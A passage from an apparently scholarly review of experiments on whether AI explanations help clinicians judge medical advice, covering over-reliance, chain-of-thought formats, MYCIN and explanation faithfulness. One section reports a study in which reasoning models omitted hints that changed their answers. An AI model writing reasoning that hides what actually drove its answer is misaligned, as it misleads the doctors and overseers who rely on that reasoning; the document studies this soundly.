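| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four figures are above the true accuracy of 73%. The researchers emphasise that when the AI was right, students treated explained advice as 15 points more accurate than it was. But they also overestimated unexplained advice by nearly 11 points, so the explanations made existing over-reliance somewhat worse.

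The model also assumes that q is the same, on average, for right and wrong advice, because a language model writes its explanation without information about whether its answer is correct. If so, a convincing explanation fails the Bayesian test for evidence, and readers are mistaken to give it any weight. But that reason doesn't establish the assumption, because a language model may write a weaker argument about a case that is hard for it, even without any sign that its answer is wrong. An expert panel's scores for the reasoning of ten leading models closely tracked the quality of their diagnoses. The students gave wrong advice less weight than right advice, and the gap was about as large with explanations (9 points) as without them (8).

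Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty would protect students. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with percentages. The researchers conclude that percentages amplify the harm, but the full results suggest a less alarming interpretation.

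| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two options with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, students who saw percentages did better, with or without an explanation. The percentages seem to have helped them, but the explanations reduced that benefit.

### Explaining only some of the advice

If a system could explain only its correct advice, the students would gain 0.73 × 6.3 = 4.6 points instead of 3.3. No system can do this reliably, because it would have to detect its own errors. Khanna and colleagues propose two substitutes. The system could explain only recommendations above the 85th percentile of its confidence, or it could explain its advice only to less competent users. They calculate that the first would bring about a third more benefit than explaining everything, and the second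 43% more.

These estimates are hard to accept. Taken literally, the first rule would explain only 15% of recommendations, so even if all of those were right, a gain of 6.3 points on each would add less than one point overall. The second rule would have to add about 4.7 points, slightly more than the 4.6 that perfect withholding could add. The researchers also value universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error, but those inputs and a 3.3-point gain give about $182 billion.

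The case for treating users differently rests on an exploratory analysis. Competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, a small net loss at this level of AI accuracy. Less competent but confident students gained 9.9 points and lost about a quarter as much. These results are a good reason to run a trial of selective explanation, which nobody has yet done with clinicians. The trial would also need to account for how users interpret advice that comes without an explanation. A doctor who knows that the system explains only its confident advice may take a missing explanation as a warning, which could be useful, but the students had no such rule to learn.

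### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In the study, 101 American radiologists typed diagnoses for 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain-of-thought explanation.

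| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations also did 7.2 points better than those with the standard answer.

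But they had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step produced 16 correct diagnoses out of 20, compared with 15 for the standard answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so one extra correct diagnosis could by itself raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The actual gain is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have got that case right anyway.

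Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the standard answer. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with chain of thought, 89.6% with the standard answer and 95.8% with the list, and chain of thought had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison drops the cases where the advice mattered most. The format may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

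The standard answer also included reasoning. It averaged 63 words, and the published example gives three sentences of it. The experiment therefore compared longer reasoning, averaging 189 words, with shorter reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures on how often radiologists followed the AI's advice don't support their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

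| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. With chain of thought, radiologists overrode wrong advice about 70% of the time, no more often than with the standard answer. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, the errors should have made them hesitate. The longer explanations seem to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

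Still, explanations three times as long did not make the radiologists noticeably more gullible, as they had the students. This is weak evidence, because the chain-of-thought group saw just four wrong diagnoses. When the first suggestion in the list of five was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time, even though this format looks the most like a doctor's own differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options seem like a complete set, so readers stop looking for a sixth.

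### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared written explanations with other kinds of explanation in two groups of people. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. It gave its prediction and confidence level, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

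| Explanation | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI's advice was right, the more it hurt when the advice was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both cases, and they gave the best overall results only because the AI was right five times in six. Going by these averages, they would do worse than a prediction with no explanation if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Lay people also followed correct advice when dermatologists had rated its written explanation as poor. When the advice was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

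In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. This task was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points overall, by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval: 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better).

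Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors, but these physicians were right about only one case in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same, though the patient might get a more harmful treatment. To test for resistance, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

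A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and they found more of them among the students than among the physicians. But someone who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the photographs it got wrong would also count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of skill, which may partly explain why deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

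Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, who seemed better able to tell which of their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. However, the text did not make their answers more accurate.

### Advice before or after the first opinion

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Some made a diagnosis before seeing it. Others saw it with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the advice hidden. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group.

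Showing the AI's advice first may have made more people defer to it. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, but that difference could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. With 153 physicians divided among eight groups, that is about four people. These results are therefore at most suggestive evidence that the advice should come second.

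Delaying advice can also make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Both findings would make sense if early advice has more influence on doctors, whether it is right or wrong.

### When the explanation is accurate but the advice is wrong

A written explanation may persuade because it contains true statements. For example, it can correctly describe cloudy patches on an X-ray but attribute them to the wrong disease. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) assessed the accuracy of explanations separately from that of the advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images: 20 with only the AI's finding (such as "pneumonia"), 20 with an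 added heat map, 20 with an added sentence or so of text, and 20 with both. The AI was right on 70% of the images, and three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

Averaged over all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The danger was greatest when wrong advice came with relatively accurate text. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

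Combining text with a heat map worked best when right advice came with an accurate explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In those cases, participants did 7.1 points better with the combination than with text alone, perhaps because the heat map let them check whether the text described the right part of the lung. When right advice came with a poor explanation or wrong advice came with an accurate one, participants tended to do worse with the combination than with no explanation.

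Participants liked text best and heat maps least. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced all the findings. A hospital that chose a system by asking its doctors which explanations they trusted would probably pick text, which made these participants most likely to accept mistakes.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

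The papers disagree partly because they emphasize different results. Spitzer and colleagues emphasize overall accuracy, which rises whenever people follow a good adviser more closely, while Khanna and colleagues emphasize the separate results for right and wrong advice. Separating the radiologists' results in the same way shows that the gain again came from accepting right advice. None of the three experiments found that text made people reject more wrong advice than a shorter answer did.

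Written explanations made students and lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, but apparently not radiologists, and the reason is unclear. The obvious explanation is expertise, since the radiologists were doing their own job and could check the argument against the scan, whereas a lay person has little to check it against. However, the groups also did different tasks, and the radiologists' "standard" advice already contained some reasoning, so the comparison would have missed any effect of the first few sentences.

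Being a doctor doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a model's errors. In the trial of 44 physicians with AI training, those whose advice contained planted errors scored more than 11 points lower than those given error-free advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether the bad advice would have lowered scores less without its fluent wording.

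*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 students who had not yet worked with patients. The researchers gave them exam questions with a correct AI explanation, a misleading one or none. The misleading explanations were written to be plausible and often started from true premises, according to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial.

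| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by the same amount, but only the misleading ones changed the answers. Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. This asymmetry is strange. Misleading explanations led students to the promoted option in about 64% of all answers, and if students simply believed what they read, correct explanations should have led a similar share to the right answer, not 23%. The two sets may have differed in something besides truth, such as how plainly they pointed to one option. The trial is good evidence that a plausible falsehood can mislead novices, but it is a poor guide to the balance of harm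 and benefit in practice, where explanations are rarely all true or all false.

### Reasoning that physicians can check

A language model's written reasoning is an account of the case that may or may not describe how the model reached its answer. Some newer systems also search guidelines, run a clinical calculator or examine part of an image. Researchers call these systems agentic because the systems themselves determine when to take these steps.

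In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three American physicians compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools on 315 cases with images. In one case, a young woman with badly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Both versions' reasoning began with adenosine, the usual treatment. The version with tools flagged the asthma, found a guideline that warned against adenosine for patients with asthma, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer.

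The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 84% of cases. When they ranked three systems' final decisions by how willing they were to adopt them, they put o3 with tools first in 49% of cases, o3 without tools in 32% and the older GPT-4o in 19%. Their most common reason for preferring the reasoning with tools was that it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected it, they usually complained that it was circular.

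A citation gives a doctor something to verify, as a box on an X-ray does, so there is a case for trusting this kind of explanation more. The system with tools was also more accurate, although it was right in only 34.9% of these difficult cases. The physicians ranked it first in 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues call the second figure over-reliance, but a ranking can't show that. A physician may rank a wrong answer first because the other two seem worse, or a right answer first because they already know it is right. The rankings also didn't affect any patient's treatment, real or simulated. The study measures trust adequately, but it doesn't establish whether visible tool use helps a doctor reject a bad plan.

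Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, take the most sceptical view. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a program appear to think. Many people also believe that computers are objective and that AI outperforms experts, and together these impressions make the program look like an authority. Appearing to think would not be enough on its own, since people don't defer to every human who can think. A reader who sees the program as an authority may let its reasons replace their own instead of weighing the two. Lack and colleagues would keep step-by-step reasoning to make models more accurate, but discourage people from asking models to justify their answers.

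Lack and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment. Their argument fits the finding that lay people followed poor explanations of skin photographs. It fits the radiologists less well, since longer reasoning did not lead them to accept more wrong diagnoses than shorter reasoning did. A general rule against asking for reasons would also deprive doctors of information they can check, such as the guideline on adenosine. Lack and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a true account of how a model reached a wrong answer would not necessarily lead anyone to reject it, because the reader would still have to recognize the error.

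### What newer models change

All of these experiments used models well behind the best ones available in December 2026. Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and Kayser and colleagues trained a much smaller model on radiology reports. The AI accuracy figures and the estimates of net benefit are therefore out of date. If an AI were right 95% of the time and explanations had the same effects as in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the net gain would be 5.7 points instead of 3.3. The gain would still be 5.5 points if explanations of wrong advice did twice as much damage.

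Khanna and colleagues expect better models to make the problem worse, because the models' explanations for wrong answers will be more convincing. Each mistake may do more harm as a result, but total harm could still fall if mistakes become rare enough. Hospitals keep a doctor in charge partly to catch the errors that remain, and more convincing explanations would make doctors worse at this either way.

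Better models might also make wrong diagnoses easier for a careful specialist to detect, because the expert panel's scores suggest that a leading model's reasoning is noticeably weaker when its diagnosis is wrong. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians can do this with current models. Newer models also don't show many of their intermediate steps, which is why Yan and colleagues chose o3. Lack and colleagues note that users often see only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

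## Should explanations be made to match clinical reasoning?

Developers often try to make an AI system's explanations resemble a doctor's reasoning, hoping that doctors will accept good advice they would otherwise reject for sounding odd. But such an explanation may describe how a doctor would have reached the answer and hide how the model reached it.

### From MYCIN to NEOMYCIN

The idea dates back at least to the 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules. One rule said roughly that if the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, it may be *Bacteroides*. A doctor could type WHY to see which rule had prompted a question, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because the program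 displayed the rules it had actually used.

Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians to rate the capabilities they would want in a computer program that gives clinical advice. The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice above every other capability listed, including never making a mistake.

But when William Clancey tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, he found that the rules left out much of the reasoning behind them. One rule ruled out tetracycline for children under eight but didn't mention that the drug stains growing teeth. Another rule, about alcoholism, first checked that the patient was an adult. Age had no bearing on the infection in that case, and the check was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank.

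Clancey responded by rebuilding MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, a program designed to work more like a physician. MYCIN had started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and searched backward through every rule that might help. NEOMYCIN used the first symptoms to suggest possible diagnoses, then chose questions that would distinguish between them. Clancey wrote this strategy as a set of general rules, so the program could also explain why it asked each question when it did.

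MYCIN prescribed about as well as doctors without reasoning the way they do. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its prescriptions for meningitis acceptable, compared with at most 62.5% for any of the Stanford faculty members. Clancey later changed the program's reasoning so that people could learn from it. The resulting program, NEOMYCIN, reasoned in a way familiar to clinicians, so its explanations could be familiar to them and still faithful to how it worked. Most developers today change only the explanation, not the model.

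### A trial of clinical explanations

In *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations Reveals Effects on Clinical Decision Behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding a clinical explanation. They gave 63 surgeons and physicians six short cases about ordering blood for an operation. The doctors decided once on their own and again after seeing an AI recommendation, which came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical language.

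| What came with the recommendation | Weight of advice | Trust score | Satisfaction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 25.8 | 18.6 |
| SHAP plot | 0.61 | 28.9 | 27.0 |
| SHAP plot and clinical explanation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 31.9 |

This is the best evidence that matching changes decisions as well as attitudes. Suppose a doctor first orders two units of blood and the system recommends six. At these averages, the doctor would settle on four units after seeing the recommendation alone and about five after seeing the clinical explanation. Five is better than four if the patient needs six units, but worse if two was right. The main results do not separate good advice from bad, so they show that clinical explanations persuade doctors, but not that doctors relied on the advice appropriately.

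The doctors with the clinical explanation also had more to read, so some of the effect may come simply from having text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they trusted the simpler method more and understood it better. But when the researchers took format into account, the simpler method's only advantage was that its text version did better than the SHAP chart, which suggests that people tended to prefer text to charts, whichever method had produced the scores.

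### Plausible and implausible surprises

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens when a model's reasons surprise clinicians. The system it tests, AICare, predicts whether patients on dialysis will die within a year and whether women carrying more than one baby will give birth early. AICare plots each patient's risk across visits, ranks the factors behind it, and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians, 13 in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics, each assessed five patients with AICare and five without it.

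Some surprises made clinicians think again. One kidney doctor usually focused on albumin and potassium, but AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the literature.

Other surprises made clinicians distrust the system. A chief physician lost confidence when AICare prioritized cystatin C, a blood protein, in a way that contradicted what she knew. Another objected that the written summary flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record had a zero for it. The model may have sensibly used the absence of the disease, and the language model may then have reported it as present. The doctor could not have told this from the summary.

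Zhu and colleagues conclude that disagreement leads to learning only if the model's reasons are clinically plausible. The interviews support this as a description of how clinicians react, but they do not show that clinicians reacted correctly, because the researchers did not report whether predictions with implausible reasons were wrong more often.

The nephrology participants were more confident in their assessments with AICare, but there was no clear evidence that the assessments were more accurate. Average confidence across all 16 participants rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them, who got 29 of 40 assessments right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians in this group went from 14 to 20 right out of 25, and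 the three junior ones went from 11 to 9 out of 15.

Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that experts were testing the model's logic, while novices were using it to organise their own thinking. Only three junior clinicians had usable screen recordings, so the difference needs to be tested in a larger study.

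### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians still ask for explanations, as they did in 1981. In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% of 33 physicians agreed it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. Nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* also rated explanations important, both before and after seeing some.

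In interviews, clinicians often approve of explanations that fit what they already think. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports that 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff compared three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen:

- a SHAP chart
- a counterfactual explanation, which gives changes to the patient's values that would have changed the prediction
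- an "anchor", a short rule listing the values that were enough to fix the prediction.

Most clinicians preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read and also matched their expectations, for example about NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. They liked the counterfactual explanation because it suggested actions, although changes that would alter a prediction are not necessarily good treatments. They found the anchor explanation too superficial.

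Psychologists at a Danish online clinic had a similar reaction to a model that suggests which treatment programme a patient needs. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found that showing factors for and against each prediction supported trust because it mirrored clinical reasoning. Presenting these factors as scores like those on familiar questionnaires also helped. But the psychologists would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview.

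Rules can also seem familiar to clinicians. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh looked at predictions of risk in pregnancy. For each of two cases, eleven preferred a combination of SHAP and fuzzy rules, which use graded categories such as "rather high" instead of sharp cut-offs. Only eight preferred the combination for the most complex case.

Clinicians want accurate predictions as well as explanations that match their reasoning. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* describes a study in which 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses saw warnings that a patient would deteriorate, along with factors from two attribution methods that sometimes disagreed. Twelve said that explanations that fit their own thinking build trust, but six said that accurate predictions mattered more than accurate explanations. One nurse would check the patient "even if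 the explanation's not that great". Every warning in the study was correct, so the clinicians never had to decide whether a strange explanation signaled a false alarm.

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, a new analysis of interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, Mingels and Penders (2026) found that clinicians valued novel insights that suited the patient's situation and cared more about how to act on an output than about technical details. An explanation that only repeats what the doctor would have thought does not provide such insights.

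Clinicians also tend to think in terms of causes, which current explanation methods may be unable to supply. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence Preferences During Diagnosis* (2026), a news report on a study that used a clinical scenario, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. However, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that explanation methods often cannot provide causal information. A developer who rewrites a SHAP chart as a causal story has to get the causes from another source.

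These studies are small, and they mostly record opinions, which are a poor guide to whether an explanation exposes mistakes.

### An explanation can be convincing and untrue

An explanation can be plausible to a clinician without being faithful to what produced the output, as the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective shows. Suppose a 30-year-old with asthma and normal blood pressure arrives with pneumonia. The model rates the risk of death as low, but would have rated it as moderate without the asthma. The hospital could show the doctor either of these explanations:

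- "Low risk because the patient is young and has normal blood pressure."
- "Low risk because the patient has asthma."

The first explanation is plausible but omits the factor that tipped the prediction, which the second identifies despite sounding absurd. A doctor who reads the first may well send the patient home, while one who reads the second will probably object, as the doctors on the original project did when they saw the asthma rule. Here, making the explanation match clinical reasoning would remove the warning that something was wrong.

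In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam object more generally to explaining individual predictions. They argue that an explanation leaves out some of what the reader wants to know. A doctor who sees part of a lung marked on a heat map, for example, will tend to assume that the model found there what a doctor would have looked for. An explanation also only approximates the model and has errors of its own, so when it looks wrong, the doctor can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation is at fault. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rely instead on thorough testing of the model, including at other hospitals.

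Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is strongest against explanations that a doctor reads at the bedside. The asthma rule, by contrast, described how a model handled every patient, and the doctors had time to think about it before anyone used the model. Ghassemi and colleagues also see a use for explanations in checking models during development.

In *To Explain or Not to Explain?*, Julia Amann and colleagues (2022) took a position between the two camps. Their test case was a system that recognises cardiac arrest during emergency calls. They concluded that the value of explanations depends on the setting, the users, the system's role in the decision, what is technically feasible and how well the algorithm has been validated. This seems right, since a dispatcher with seconds to act cannot study an explanation that might help a specialist planning treatment over a week. But it does not answer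 the objection about faithfulness, because even a specialist with time to study an explanation can be misled if it misstates how the system reached its advice.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Written reasoning can be unfaithful in the same way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning supported the answer without mentioning the hint.

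Both models are now old, and these were not real patients. But medical records are full of hints. If a colleague has written "probable pneumonia" in the notes, a model could copy that diagnosis and then cite the fever and the X-ray to support it. The doctor would take this as an independent second opinion, although it was partly based on the colleague's note.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that fluent explanations may not reflect the computations behind an answer, and uses tests that change the case instead of relying on the explanation's text. One test adds a description of the patient's demographic group to the start of the case. If the diagnosis changes and the explanation doesn't mention the group, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the diagnosis. A doctor reading a single explanation can't run such tests, though a developer can run them on thousands of cases.

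Asking experts to grade the reasoning does not solve this, because a medically sound argument need not be the one that produced the answer.

### A shortcut or a discovery

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and its explanation cites cloudy tissue at the base of the lung, when the model actually relied on a metal token in the corner of the film. The explanation hides this flaw, so the hospital keeps using a model that will fail elsewhere. If the model had instead relied on a faint sign of infection that no radiologist has described, clinicians would miss the discovery because the explanation cites only a familiar sign.

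A faithful explanation would show doctors the unfamiliar grounds for the advice, but not whether those grounds were sound. Doctors might well reject both the new sign and the token, which is Nagendran and colleagues' plausibility paradox. Under Sonna and Grastien's strict audit, both would count as misaligned.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides of this problem. Supporters of explanations hope that odd correlations will turn out to be unknown biological relationships. Other writers reply, much as London does, that a convincing mechanism can be wrong. For example, extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, found that two of these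 drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths. An explanation that recommended the drugs because they suppressed extra beats would have sounded convincing to most cardiologists at the time.

Fit with current medical knowledge is therefore useful evidence about whether the basis for a model's advice is sound, but it can't settle the question. Researchers have to test the association the model relies on in new patients, usually in a trial if the advice is about treatment.

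### Rewording the explanation

The simplest way to match clinical reasoning is to rewrite the model's explanation without changing the model. There is a need for this, since clinicians in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* did not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written by a language model from SHAP scores increased their trust in predictions about heartbeats. The cardiologists only rated the reports, so the survey does not show whether the reports helped them catch errors.

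The cost depends on what the rewording removes. Take the earlier example of a model that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, with explanations that look odd in 20% of the cases it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Suppose the doctor double-checks every patient whose explanation looks odd. (The numbers are again made up.)

| Explanations | Patients to double-check | Wrong advice among them |
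|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 60 |
| Rewritten so that 95% sound sensible, whether the advice is right or wrong | 50 | 5 |
| Corrected where they misdescribed sound reasoning | 105 | 60 |

Rewriting every explanation in a reassuring clinical style reduces the doctor's work but hides 55 of the 60 errors that odd explanations would have flagged. Correcting misdescriptions, such as the reversed chest-pain labels in the heart disease data, also makes explanations look more sensible, but only where the reasoning was sound. In the last row, the doctor checks fewer than half as many patients as at first and still reviews the same 60 errors. A developer can find out which kind of rewording a system does by showing clinicians the old and new explanations for cases with known answers.

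Zhu and colleagues suggest linking each statement in a written summary to the data behind it. A doctor who clicked on "digestive disease" would then see the zero. The links would show when a summary contradicts the record, but not when it cites true facts the model never used.

### Constraining the model to clinical concepts

A developer can instead make the model reason with concepts that doctors use, as Clancey did, so that its explanation can be both plausible and faithful. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) describes a modern version that works from a network of encoded medical knowledge and lets a language model write only what the encoded rules support. All 20,160 of its records of reasoning about a patient and a disease were complete. Das notes that this completeness makes the system auditable but doesn't show that its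 conclusions are correct or useful, since a rule can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

Image models can work with clinical concepts too. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) trained a model to grade arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. It first estimated signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and then calculated the grade from those estimates alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A doctor who disagreed with the estimate for a bone spur could correct it and see how the grade changed.

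Constraints need not reduce accuracy when doctors already know the important signs. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* reaches this conclusion about a model that uses standard measurements from heart tracings to detect thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The model relied mainly on signs that cardiologists recognise. In Lai and colleagues' study of heart risk, constraints based on published evidence improved accuracy.

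Limiting a model to known clinical signs is a drawback when those signs leave something out. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) used knee X-rays from the same long-running arthritis study as Koh and colleagues, but trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologists' grade. Standard severity grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between racial groups, while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the usual grades did not capture. A model limited to the signs behind those grades would probably have missed much of it too, even though its explanations would have looked reasonable.

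### Linking an unfamiliar finding to outside evidence

A system can also keep showing a factor that seems strange and help the doctor check whether it has been studied. Clinicians who used AICare asked for this kind of help, including links from counter-intuitive findings to guidelines. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) observed that clinicians already often check one another's suggestions against published research, and designed a system that shows relevant studies beside the AI's advice.

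This approach keeps the warning that rewording can remove, and it does not limit the model to what doctors already know. But reading the evidence takes the doctor time, and a link between a factor and a disease in other patients does not prove that the model used the factor properly for this patient. A search can also find support for a mistake, just as some researchers found medical reasons for the reversed chest-pain result, so the system would need to search for evidence against the finding as well as for it.

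Outside evidence is also least likely to exist when the system has made a real discovery. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a system suppress its generated text if it cannot retrieve specific, reliable evidence, so that it does not invent something plausible. The system should still show the unfamiliar factor and state that the search found nothing. Otherwise the doctor would not know that the advice depends on an untested association.

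## What else helps clinicians use advice whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Sometimes a doctor still can't see the grounds for a recommendation after reading the explanation and searching the literature. Without understanding the model, the doctor may still be able to find out how often the system is right about similar patients, use the advice as a reason to think again, or rely on a trial of the system.

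### Accuracy on similar patients

A system can be much less accurate for unusual patients than it is on average, so a doctor needs to know its accuracy for patients like the one being treated. To estimate this, a developer groups similar patients from past cases with known answers and calculates how often the model was right in each group. The screen can then show the accuracy for the new patient's group beside the advice.

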